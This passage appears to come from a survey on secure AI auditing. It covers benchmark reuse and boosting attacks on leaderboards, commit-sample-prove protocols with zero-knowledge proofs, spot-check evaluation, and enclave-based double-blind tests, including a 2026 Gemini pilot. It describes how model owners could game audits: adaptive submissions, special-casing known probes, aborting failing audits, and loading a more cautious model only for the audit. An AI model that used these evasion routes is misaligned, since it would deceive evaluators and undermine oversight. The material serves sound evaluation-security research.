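For a test with 100 probes, n² is 10,000, which is about how many scores the ARC organisers estimated they had given on their 100 private tasks. The theorems leave out constant factors, so they don't show that the ARC tasks had reached a limit. The Ladder and Thresholdout can handle far more than n² submissions because neither gives an accurate new answer to each one. The Ladder reports only the best score so far, and Thresholdout stops once it has reported a fixed number of failures.

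### Several scores instead of one

A safety audit usually reports several results, for example on weapons, cyberattacks and unnecessary refusals, and readers will weigh these differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can undo most of the Ladder's protection.

Suppose an organiser measures two kinds of error. The first model has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. If the organiser publishes only new records for the average error, the third model gets no new score, because its average of 50% is worse than the second model's 40%. But the third model is the best choice for anyone who cares only about the second kind of error, so an organiser who wants to serve those people has to publish its score too.

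Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the greatest number of models that can arrive one after another, each better than all earlier ones by a fixed margin γ under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With one criterion, the capacity is at most about 1/γ, which is why the Ladder works. If readers may weight the criteria as they like, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

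Their main theorem gives the number of test items an organiser needs to keep the published best scores accurate under any weighting of the criteria, for k submissions and a fixed level of accuracy. When the number of criteria is fixed, this requirement grows like log k. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, it grows like √k. Between these two cases, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

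The proof starts from a sequence of models, each certain to be the best under some weighting, whatever the hidden data contain. The developer ties each model's score to a question about the hidden data, so that the answer shifts the score slightly. Because each model is the best under its weighting, the organiser has to publish its score, and the developer can work out the answer. Reporting only the best scores can therefore require as much data as answering every question.

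Publishing only the name of the best model still lets the developer learn about the secret probes. The developer can submit two nearly identical models, one whose score depends on the unknown quantity and one whose score the developer has chosen. The winner shows which score is higher, and repeated comparisons narrow down the unknown quantity.

### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether this matters at realistic sizes, Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They split each benchmark's questions into a small set for preparing the attack, a reused set that supplied the feedback, and a held-out set for checking the outcome. They used the preparation set to choose two models that tended to make different mistakes. They then built thousands of routers, programs that send each prompt to one of the two models according to a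 random rule.

One experiment compared two kinds of feedback for an attacker submitting routers, which choose between two models on each prompt. With overall scores, the attacker saw a router's average score only if it set a new record. With task scores, also called Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's result on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The final router followed the majority vote of the routers that had looked good. In this form of the boosting attack, only the final submission depended on the feedback.

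Each benchmark had 250 trials, with 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others. A trial's gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the published best score and the best score on the held-out questions. The table shows the gap that nine in ten trials did not exceed. A false winner is a final router that beat every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

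| Benchmark | Gap with task scores | Gap with overall scores | False winners with task scores | False winners with overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every first place on the reused questions was false. On all four benchmarks, the attack was more successful with task scores than with overall scores, but overall scores did not prevent it. In this comparison the organiser published every new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a clear improvement. When Allouah and Duchi added a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with overall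 scores but only to 66.8% with task scores.

Making 32,768 submissions at five a day would take about 18 years. The attacker could succeed with fewer, because the share of false winners under task scores rose quickly and then levelled off.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. In their Frontier Ladder, the organiser keeps a list of published results and checks whether each new model beats everything on the list by a clear margin under any permitted weighting. If it does, the organiser adds the model's scores to the list. Otherwise, the organiser publishes nothing new. The organiser adds noise to both the comparison and the published scores to make the method differentially private.

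The organiser has to check every weighting of the criteria, not only the one somebody has just asked about. Suppose the only published model makes no errors on the first criterion and always fails the second, while a new model does the opposite. The new model looks useless to someone who cares only about the first criterion. If the organiser discarded it for that reason, the next person, who cares only about the second, would never hear of the better model.

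The frontier capacity limits how often the list can grow, so with a few criteria the Frontier Ladder needs only about log k test items, apart from a factor that depends on the number of criteria. With many criteria, an organiser does better to publish the best score with noise each time, which takes about √k test items. Restricting the weightings also limits additions to the list. For example, if readers can compare models on only one criterion at a time, five criteria and a margin of ten percentage points allow at most 51 additions.

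Allouah and Duchi show that a determined attacker can exploit detailed scores, and that the reassuring record of tests with a single score may not carry over to tests that report such detail. They don't show how often this happens when developers are only trying to build better models. To find out, someone would have to trace which comparisons shaped later models and then test those models on fresh data. It is also unknown whether a simpler method than theirs would work with realistic numbers of test items.

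### What an honest owner needs to know

All these methods work by telling the owner less, which is hard on an honest owner. Suppose a model answers 4% of prompts unacceptably and the limit is 5%. With 100 probes, it fails the audit by chance about one time in five. If the auditor says only "fail", the owner can't tell whether the model has a fault or the draw of probes was unlucky. Submitting the same model again won't help, because it will give the same answers to the same hidden probes. The owner has to change a model that met the standard, without knowing what to change.

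The auditor could instead name the categories, out of ten, in which it found unacceptable answers. This would show the owner where to look, but it would raise the number of possible failure notices from one to 1,023. For a model with 20% unacceptable answers, the limit on the chance of a false pass would be about 1.9% over two attempts, compared with 0.04% over 20 attempts when the auditor reports only pass or fail. Over three attempts there would be no useful limit, so an auditor with 100 probes can give this feedback only once.

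Competition organisers have the same problem. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say that limiting submissions and rounding scores also makes it harder for honest contestants to improve their models. Allouah and Duchi found that a large enough margin made the published scores less accurate again, because it also kept out real improvements. They add that restricting the comparisons would prevent some users from comparing models on the tasks that matter to them.

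An auditor can explain the results in full once it has stopped using the probes. Renggli and colleagues suggest giving developers the old test set when a new one replaces it, so that they can use it to develop the next model. The drawbacks are that the owner has to wait for the explanation and the auditor has to pay for new probes.

If an owner wants to fix a fault now, the auditor could draw a separate sample of the same kind and hand over every failure it finds there. A model that answers 20% of prompts unacceptably will give about 40 bad answers in a sample of 200. The owner can learn a lot from those answers, but nothing about which probes decide the verdict. The main drawback is having to score another 200 answers.

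A separate sample doesn't help an owner contest the verdict, because the owner has to see the answer it thinks the auditor misjudged, along with the prompt. The auditor can show the owner the six answers that justify the failure and replace those six probes before the next audit. Sixteen appeals would then require 96 new probes. Without replacements, they would reveal nearly the whole test.

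## Fixing the model before the probes are drawn

Seeing a probe helps an owner only if the owner can still change the model, so an auditor who collects the model before choosing the probes doesn't need to keep them secret. Suppose the insurance company hands in its model on Monday, the auditor picks the claims on Tuesday, and the company may read them all on Wednesday. The claims can't leak before the auditor picks them, and by then the company can no longer change its model.

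The company won't want to hand its model to anyone, and the auditor won't take its word that the model hasn't changed. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs deal with both problems.

### Sealing a model without showing it

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The owner takes its model h and a random string ρ, computes

com = Commit(h; ρ)

and sends the auditor the result, which can be as short as a line of text. One simple method is to join the random string to the model file and compute a hash, a fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single bit of the file.

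The commitment must be hiding, meaning that the auditor learns nothing about the model from it, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot feasibly compute a second model that fits it. Without the random string, a rival who suspected that the company was using a particular public model could hash that model and compare the result with the commitment. If the weights are public anyway, the owner can publish them before the draw.

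With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can prove a claim about the committed model without revealing it. Both sides know the commitment and the probes, but only the owner knows the model h and the random string ρ. The owner proves that it has a model and a random string that match the commitment, and that this model makes no more than the permitted number of errors on the probes. If the claim is true, an honest owner always succeeds (completeness). If it is false, the owner has only a tiny chance of succeeding (soundness). The auditor learns only that the claim is true (zero knowledge).

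In *zkLLMPoT*, the owner turns each layer of a language model into polynomial equations and commits to the intermediate results. The auditor then checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials can agree at only a small share of the possible points, so a false result will almost certainly fail the check.

### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues combine the two tools in a protocol they call commit-sample-prove:

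1. The owner sends the auditor a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws n probes at random and sends them to the owner, with the correct answers.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the pass mark on those probes.
4. The auditor announces the verdict, and the commitment from step 1 now identifies the certified model.

For an accuracy audit, let t be the error rate that the auditor considers acceptable and δ a margin for luck. The model passes if its error rate on the probes is at most t + δ. If its true error rate is ℓ, then

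Pr(fail) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²) when ℓ ≤ t

Pr(pass) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²) when ℓ > t + 2δ

The margin appears twice because sampling error can go in either direction. A model with a true rate of exactly t may do slightly worse on the sample, so the auditor sets the pass mark at t + δ to avoid failing it. But a model with a higher true rate may do slightly better on the sample, so one that passes could have a true rate of up to t + 2δ. A model with a true rate between t and t + 2δ may pass or fail.

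Both error probabilities are below 0.001 with 10,000 probes and a margin of 0.02, and also with 40,000 probes and a margin of 0.01. An auditor who wants to be confident of 95% accuracy has to work backwards from the last column of this table.

| Probes | Margin | Error rate that almost always passes | Pass mark | Highest error rate consistent with a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | 5% | 7% | 9% |
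| 10,000 | 2 points | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 3% | 4% | 5% |

So the extra 30,000 probes mainly help honest owners, who can be confident of passing with an error rate of 3% instead of 1%.

The same template works for any property the auditor can estimate from a random sample. For demographic parity, the pass mark is t + 2δ and the guaranteed limit is t + 4δ, because the auditor estimates a separate rate for each group and each can be off by δ. The relevant number of probes is the number from the smaller group.

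The proof must also cover an owner that might have two models that fit one commitment and use whichever suits the probes. Luck and colleagues imagine rewinding this owner to the moment just after it sent the commitment and giving it different probes. If it passes again with the same model, that model has done well on probes drawn after the owner fixed it, which is unlikely unless the model is good. If it passes with a different model, it has broken the commitment, which is supposed to be infeasible.

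### Why the proof alone isn't enough

The cryptography works exactly as before if steps 1 and 2 are swapped. The company can then build its model around the 10,000 claims, commit to the model and prove that it makes no errors on them. The proof is sound because that statement is true, but it covers only those claims.

The auditor needs a statistical argument to generalize from the list to future customers, and that argument depends on the model being independent of the list. This independence has to come from outside the proof system, so existing proof systems can be reused. According to Luck and colleagues, three published schemes for proving accuracy fit into step 3 with little or no change, even though an owner who knows the test data can cheat when any of them is used alone.

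Proving that the owner trained the model correctly doesn't help either, since an owner who chooses the training data can forge it. Such proofs are also slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* cites one system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier by current standards. With commit-sample-prove, the auditor doesn't need to know how the owner made the model, because a bad model is unlikely to pass however it was made.

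A few properties do depend on the training itself. An auditor can't easily use probes to test whether training protected the privacy of the people in the data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record so that the owner couldn't enter it several times. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other forgeries.

### Everything that affects the answer

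A chatbot's answers depend on more than its weights. If the commitment leaves out the standing instructions that the owner puts before every conversation, or a filter on the output, the owner can change those after seeing the probes. Random word choice could also let an owner run each probe many times and prove only the best answer. In the systems that Gong, Liu and Li (2026) describe in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, a public seed fixed in advance determines the random choices. The auditor should also fix the scoring rule before the draw, or the two sides could argue afterwards about which rule was meant.

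In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses what to measure and what range of results to accept before the owner commits to the weights. The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so the certificate covers only that copy. The score must be computable from the model's output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to produce a given refusal. If people have to judge the answers, the auditor can ask for them, each with a proof that the committed model produced it.

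Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, while checking it took less than half a second. These times are for 512-token sequences (tokens are words or pieces of words) and include only the operations that the prototype covers. At 131 seconds each, 10,000 probes would take about 15 days on one machine.

An owner who has seen the probes can also work out the model's score before the proof begins. If the model is going to fail, the owner may report a technical fault and ask to start again with a different one. The auditor should count an abandoned audit as a failure.

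### What a hundred audits use up

After the audit, the company has 10,000 claims with the correct decisions. It could build its next model around them, so the auditor can't use them again for this company, or for any other that might have received a copy. A hundred audits therefore require a million claims, or four million with the smaller margin. If an expert needs three minutes to determine the correct decision on each claim, a million claims would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of one person's work.

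The risk of passing a bad model also grows with the number of audits. It is at most 0.067% for one audit of a bad model, but across 100 such audits the probability of passing at least one is at most 6.7%. To keep that probability below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 15,300 claims per audit, or 1.5 million in total.

This total can be reduced in several ways. Hoeffding's bound allows for error rates near 50%, where random variation is greatest. For limits of 5% and 9%, as in the first row of the table, an exact calculation shows that about 2,000 claims are enough to keep both error probabilities below 0.001. That reduces the total for 100 audits to 200,000 claims.

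The auditor can also test many models on the same claims, as long as every owner has committed to a model before anyone sees the claims. If 100 insurers commit by the same deadline, one draw of 15,300 claims is enough for all of them, even by Hoeffding's bound. This doesn't help an insurer that fails and wants to try again the next month.

If the auditor can keep the probes hidden, 15,300 claims are also enough for one owner to make 100 attempts in a row, provided that the owner hears only "fail" until its first pass and the auditor then retires the claims. Secrecy therefore reduces the number of claims needed in this example by about 99%, but not if the probes leak. Luck and colleagues list hiding the data during the audit and continuously auditing on customers' own queries as alternatives to regularly collecting fresh data.

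### Is it still the same model?

A company that has passed the audit could then use a different model from the one certified. To rule this out, it can publish the commitment, perhaps signed by the auditor, and attach to each decision a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from the customer's input.

This is too slow to do for every answer from a language model. According to Gong and colleagues, an earlier system called zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. But they point out that the owner can answer immediately and later prove only the calls an auditor selects. If the owner uses a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks will catch it about 95% of the time. The auditor must choose the calls after the owner has answered them, because otherwise the owner could use the certified model for just those calls.

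Such a proof shows only that the answer is the one the committed model gives, not how much computing the owner did. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter check, in which the owner commits to the intermediate results of a run and reveals only selected rows from each layer.

Later checks need a reliable record of what the customer asked and what the owner replied. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each customer a short cryptographic receipt tying the answer to the model and its training data. A customer who suspects unfair treatment can present the receipt months later, and the owner can't substitute a different model for the investigation. The paper also requires the system to identify anyone who breaks off an audit, since otherwise an owner could block investigations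 without consequences.

An owner who updates the model needs a new commitment and a new audit. A company that updates its model every week needs 52 audits a year, or 520,000 probes if each audit uses 10,000.

### Letting the owner do most of the scoring

In September 2026, *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* set out ways for an auditor to hand most of the evaluation work to the owner without having to trust the owner. The simplest is a spot check. The auditor draws 10,000 prompts, and the owner runs the model on all of them, scores the answers and reports which ones are unacceptable. The auditor then picks a few prompts at random and scores those answers itself.

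Suppose the owner reports that 500 of 10,000 answers, or 5%, are unacceptable, when at least 700 are. The owner must have mislabelled at least 200 answers, or 2% of the total. If the auditor scores 350 answers at random instead of all 10,000, the chance of missing every false label is at most 0.98³⁵⁰, which is less than 0.001.

In general, let g be the gap between the largest error in the owner's claim that the auditor will tolerate and the smallest error it must catch. The owner needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, and the auditor needs on the order of 1/g. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the owner's work and doubles the auditor's. The paper proves that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

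In another version, the owner states only the total number of unacceptable answers, instead of sending all 10,000 results, and then gives the subtotals for the two halves of the list. The auditor checks that the subtotals add up to the total and picks one half at random. The owner splits that half again, and so on until a single answer is left, which the auditor scores. If the total is false, at least one of the subtotals must be false too, so an auditor who repeats the whole process often enough is very likely to reach a false result.

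People don't always agree on what is unacceptable, so an honest owner's scores will sometimes differ from the auditor's. For yes-or-no scores, the method still works if the gap is more than twice the rate of disagreement. With a gap of four points, the auditor needs roughly four times as many checks at 1% disagreement as at none, and the guarantee no longer holds at 2%.

Spot checks reduce the amount of scoring, but an auditor drawing prompts from a real population still needs to collect on the order of 1/g² fresh ones, however it questions the owner. If the prompts come from a public generator, a program that turns random numbers into prompts, everyone can produce the same list from one random number. The paper suggests taking that number from a lottery drawn after the owner has fixed the model. The owner then evaluates the whole list once, and any number of auditors can check the results.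 The same list can be used for several scoring rules if they are fixed in advance. Going from one rule to 100 makes the list only about 60% longer while keeping the chance of an unrepresentative list at 0.1%.

A small secret remains, because the owner must not learn which answers an auditor will check before it has reported its results.

These protocols assume that the model stays fixed, and the paper leaves combining them with cryptographic proofs to future work. The combination looks promising because the owner could commit to its model, report results for 10,000 prompts and prove only the 350 answers that the auditor selects. At 131 seconds per proof, that would take about 13 hours, compared with 15 days to prove all 10,000.

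### When the owner supplies the probes

Insurance companies have many claims and auditors have few, so auditors may want the company to supply the test data. In P2NIA, for example, the owner supplies synthetic records made from part of its training data. The owner then knows the test data in advance. Luck and colleagues point out that this problem would remain even if the owner proved that the answers were genuine and that it had trained the model correctly.

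Drawing the probes at random from a large pool doesn't help much either if the company supplies the pool. Suppose the company provides a million claims and commits to its model before the auditor picks 10,000 of them. The company couldn't have known which claims the auditor would pick, so the result is a good estimate of the error rate on the million. But the company may have left the difficult claims out of the pool, or special-cased every claim in it.

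A better source is claims that customers file after the company has committed to its model. The company can't have prepared for those individually, though it might still withhold a few unfavorable ones from the auditor. OATH guards against this by sending the auditor commitments to customers' queries and the model's answers as they occur. It assumes that customers don't collude with the model's owner. Otherwise, a company could ask its friends to submit thousands of easy claims.

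### A public generator with a secret seed

If a program generates the probes, the auditor can publish the program and keep secret only the seed, the random number from which the program makes them. The owner can then produce as many practice prompts as it likes. This is harmless if the generator is varied enough, because a model can then do well on its prompts in general only by learning to handle that kind of prompt.

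But a long seed doesn't guarantee varied prompts. A template that combines 50 verbs with 200 substances yields only 10,000 different prompts, and an owner can special-case them all. The certificate would still be correct, since the model does behave well on everything the generator can produce, but it would be little evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts.

To apply the result to real users, the auditor needs to know how much the generated prompts differ from real ones. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* uses the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If τ is 10%, a rate certified at 5% could be as high as 15% in real use. The problem is worse for small groups. Even if τ is 1%, the error bound for a group that makes up 10% of the generated data is 22 percentage points. The protocols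 don't measure τ, and estimating it may take a large sample of real prompts, which the auditor was trying to avoid.

Someone also has to choose the seed. An owner who could influence it would try many seeds and keep the one on which its model did best. Using a lottery number as the seed avoids this, provided both sides agree beforehand exactly how to turn the number into probes.

### A distribution the owner can imitate

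An owner may know the auditor's distribution well enough to produce realistic probes of its own. The insurer has years of old claims and could train on a million that look just like the auditor's. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which holds for any model fixed before the draw, whatever its owner knew. If training on imitation claims makes the model decide 95% of fresh claims correctly, it is 95% accurate on that kind of claim.

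The insurer can still exploit knowing which claims the auditor is unlikely to draw. If the auditor samples from only three regions, the insurer can have the model deny every claim from a fourth. The insurer can also choose which mistakes the model makes. In an audit that allows a true error rate of up to 9%, it could wrongly deny the most expensive 5% of claims, decide all the others correctly, and be almost certain to pass.

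To prevent this, the auditor has to set a separate limit for large claims and draw enough of them to check it. A random sample of 10,000 claims contains only about 500 from the top 5%, which by Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of about nine points at the same confidence. For a margin of two points, the auditor needs 10,000 large claims. It can draw them directly if it has a list of them, but otherwise it would have to go through about 200,000 claims.

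## Running the audit so that the owner never sees the probes

An auditor who has collected 10,000 large claims will want to reuse them. This is safe only if the company never reads them, even though its model has to decide them.

If a model's weights are public, the auditor can download them and run the test in private. If the weights are private, normally either the owner has to share them or the auditor has to reveal the probes, and it is usually the auditor who gives way. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

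### Promises not to look

An owner that has promised not to log the evaluator's prompts can still let them into its training data by mistake, because a company that trains on some of its users' conversations may struggle to recognise which ones came from an evaluator. A contract helps mainly after someone has discovered a breach.

Researchers without such an agreement have given model owners a lot of test data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that tested language models. In 42% of them, the researchers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by using a form of access that didn't rule out training on the conversations. The survey counted about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on these items, but the figures don't show whether it did.

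An owner may also have the test because it paid to have it made. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on this material.

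Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But outsiders had thought FrontierMath was an independent secret test, which it wasn't for OpenAI. To address this, Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems. With so few problems, though, a model would have to score more than ten points lower on them than on the rest before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Sharing a computer without sharing secrets

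The two sides could give the model and the probes to a third party they both trust, rather than rely on the owner's promise. They could also replace the third party with a secure enclave or with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which two computers jointly compute a result by exchanging messages that look random to each of them. Rajore and colleagues built a system that supports all three options and timed it on several models. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, a small language model, on a test of 5,153 items. The totals are calculated from the time per item.

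| Who runs the test | What the two sides must trust | Time per item | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party | The third party, with everything | 0.0530 seconds | 273 seconds |
| A secure enclave | The chip makers and the enclave's software | 0.0535 seconds | 276 seconds |
| Both sides jointly, by cryptography | Each other to follow the procedure | 12.27 seconds | 17.6 hours |

The enclave added about 1% to the running time here and about 18% for BERT, a much smaller model. The cryptographic method was more than 200 times slower than the third party and required the two computers to exchange about 199 terabytes of data. It also assumes that both sides know the model's architecture, which many owners keep secret, but it doesn't depend on any chip maker.

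### How an auditor checks an enclave

Besides hiding the contents of memory from the machine's operator, an enclave is meant to stop the operator from running a different program from the one the customer asked for and returning false results. Trask and colleagues and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe much the same procedure:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
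2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it. The hashes together identify everything from the firmware to the application.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the new public key and a random number chosen by the auditor.
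5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
6. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts its probes so that only this enclave can open them. The owner makes the same checks and sends its weights.

Steps 4 and 5 are called remote attestation. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The public key in the report lets the auditor confirm that it is sending its probes to the enclave it has just checked and not to another machine.

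A matching hash shows which software is running, but not what that software does. To find out, the auditor or someone it trusts must be able to read the source code, build the program and get exactly the same file (a reproducible build). One honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. The auditor must also make sure that the software doesn't let the data out. For instance, an administrator who can log in remotely could copy the probes while the approved program runs exactly as promised.

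The hashes also don't cover files that the enclave loads later. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems in a WhatsApp enclave system, eight of them serious. The system read some of its configuration files after taking the hashes. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have added a line to one of these files that made the enclave load a hostile program, and the attestation report would have looked the same.

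Even a careful auditor has to take the chip maker's word for the lowest layers of firmware, which are closed-source. The protection fails if anyone extracts the secrets from a chip. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to break the system, and that the two have little reason to conspire against a customer.

Attestation can also assure customers that they are using the model that was audited. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave publishes a signed record that ties a single overall result to hashes of the model, the test and the scoring program. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which loads only weights with the same hash. If everyone trusts the hardware, this achieves the same thing as a commitment followed by a proof for each answer, with far less computing.

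### Code that neither side will show

The enclave can keep each side's secrets from the other only if both have approved the program it runs. This is easy when the program is public. But the owner of a language model may not want to reveal the code that runs the model, and the auditor may not want to reveal its scoring method. If the auditor approves code it can't read, that code might send the probes to the owner.

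Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic on arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. A language model consists almost entirely of such operations, so the owner can hide how the model combines them, and the auditor still knows that the hidden code can't transmit the auditor's prompts.

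The auditors can write code for a model they can't see by testing the code on a mock version, which accepts the same kind of input and returns the same kind of output but contains nothing confidential.

### The pilot of August 2026

Google DeepMind supplied the model for the pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and inexpensive and was released the year before. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that collects each side's files and approvals. Two evaluators ran separate tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

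The MLCommons prompts belong to AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. For the pilot, MLCommons used a reserve set that nobody had ever run on any model, with prompts on subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Choosing unused prompts was sensible because an enclave can't restore the secrecy of prompts that evaluators have already sent to an owner's servers.

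The test with AVERI ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip, both with enclave features. In PySyft's procedure, each side checks the attestation report, uploads its encrypted material and reviews the other's code. The enclave runs no code until both sides have approved it. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

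In the general design, the enclave returns only summary figures to the evaluator and then shuts down. AVERI instead received the model's answers, decrypted them, and had its staff score them outside the enclave. The attestation can therefore show which software produced the answers but not whether AVERI scored them correctly.

The technical report includes neither scores nor the number of prompts each evaluator used. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations with real secrets can complete the procedure, not that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. Every named author works for one of the five participating organisations.

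### What it costs

The report's figure for the enclave's computing overhead, under 5%, comes from Nvidia and not from measurements in the pilot. That figure is plausible for a model of this kind, given what Rajore and colleagues measured on the same type of chip.

An enclave without a graphics chip costs far more. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B in one on Amazon's cloud, where processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about 110 times slower. They had to compress the model to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. Part of the gap came from other settings, but an auditor who tests a compressed model is testing something slightly different from the product.

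The larger burden is probably people's time. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that.

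For a real audit, lawyers and security staff also have to approve the arrangement. According to the report on the 2026 pilot, legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, though it doesn't give how long they took. These delays are easier to fit into an annual audit than into weekly tests of new versions, unless the parties can reuse most of the paperwork and the approved code.

The pilot's model fitted on one graphics chip, but the largest models need clusters of them. The 2024 rehearsal report warns that the timing of messages between enclaves in a cluster could reveal information about the model, so an owner might have new objections to a larger test.

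### How blind was the owner?

In the pilot, Google owned the model and operated the machine, so the auditor's main adversary was in the best position to attack. Google would still have needed to get around Intel's and Nvidia's protections to read the memory directly, but it had other advantages.

Trask and colleagues' report on the pilot acknowledges that the approved-list method didn't cover everything. Gemini relied on Google's proprietary code, which would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it and the enclave couldn't confine all of it to approved functions. The team told AVERI about these limits, and AVERI accepted them. The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because they require private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to rely on Google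 to confirm that a Google machine was running the right software.

None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. Isaac and colleagues, announcing the pilot for Google DeepMind, said that the company could "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stayed private. That claim is too strong for a system containing unread code. The pilot gave good protection against prompts accidentally ending up in a training set, which is probably the more common problem, but less against an owner determined to read them.

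*Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, by the security firm CENSUS, reports similar findings from independent tests on Google's A3 machines, the type used in the pilot. Attestation and isolation worked as intended. But the machines also measured firmware whose source code wasn't available, and vendor-managed services meant the customer had to trust more parties.

A cloud company also decides which of its machines runs each job. The blogger deeglaze points out in *Move fast, make shit* that an operator who had extracted the secrets from a single chip could send a chosen customer's work to the machine containing it. That would be a lot of effort to obtain a few thousand prompts, but it is more plausible if a billion-dollar product depends on the audit's verdict.

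It would be better to run the enclave on the cloud of a company with no stake in the result, and to have someone other than the owner verify the attestation. The 2024 rehearsal used Microsoft's cloud for a test between Anthropic and the UK institute. But a neutral company may be hard to find, because many cloud companies invest in AI developers or build models themselves.

Using several brands of enclave doesn't solve the problem either. Schnabl and colleagues explain that running the same audit on several kinds of hardware makes the result more credible, because each reader can rely on the kind they trust. But every extra enclave holds another copy of the probes and the weights, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

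### Leaks that an enclave can't stop

The people who write the prompts can leak them, so even a double-blind test depends on contracts for its secrecy. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the working group behind AILuminate includes AI developers such as Amazon and Anthropic, as well as AVERI. The group defined the hazards and the rules for judging answers, so its members know a good deal about the kind of test to expect. MLCommons kept the reserve prompts under non-disclosure agreements and didn't share them widely within the group.

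Feedback to the owner must still be limited when the audit runs in an enclave, because a list of failed prompts would reveal those probes, and boosting requires only the scores. Publishing a signed result for every version, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, would give the owner a reliable record of results to work from.

The owner also knows that the enclave is for an audit, because it has to load the model there. It can therefore load a more cautious model than the one its customers use, even though it can't special-case prompts it has never seen. Schnabl and colleagues propose customer checks that would expose this. The pilot report describes no such check for Gemini's users.

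### A secret test can still be a poor one

Outsiders can't find bad prompts if they can't read them. Mathematicians and programmers have found many wrong answers in public benchmarks just by reading them. Rajore and colleagues therefore argue that someone independent should check the quality of a private dataset, though this lets one more party see the probes.

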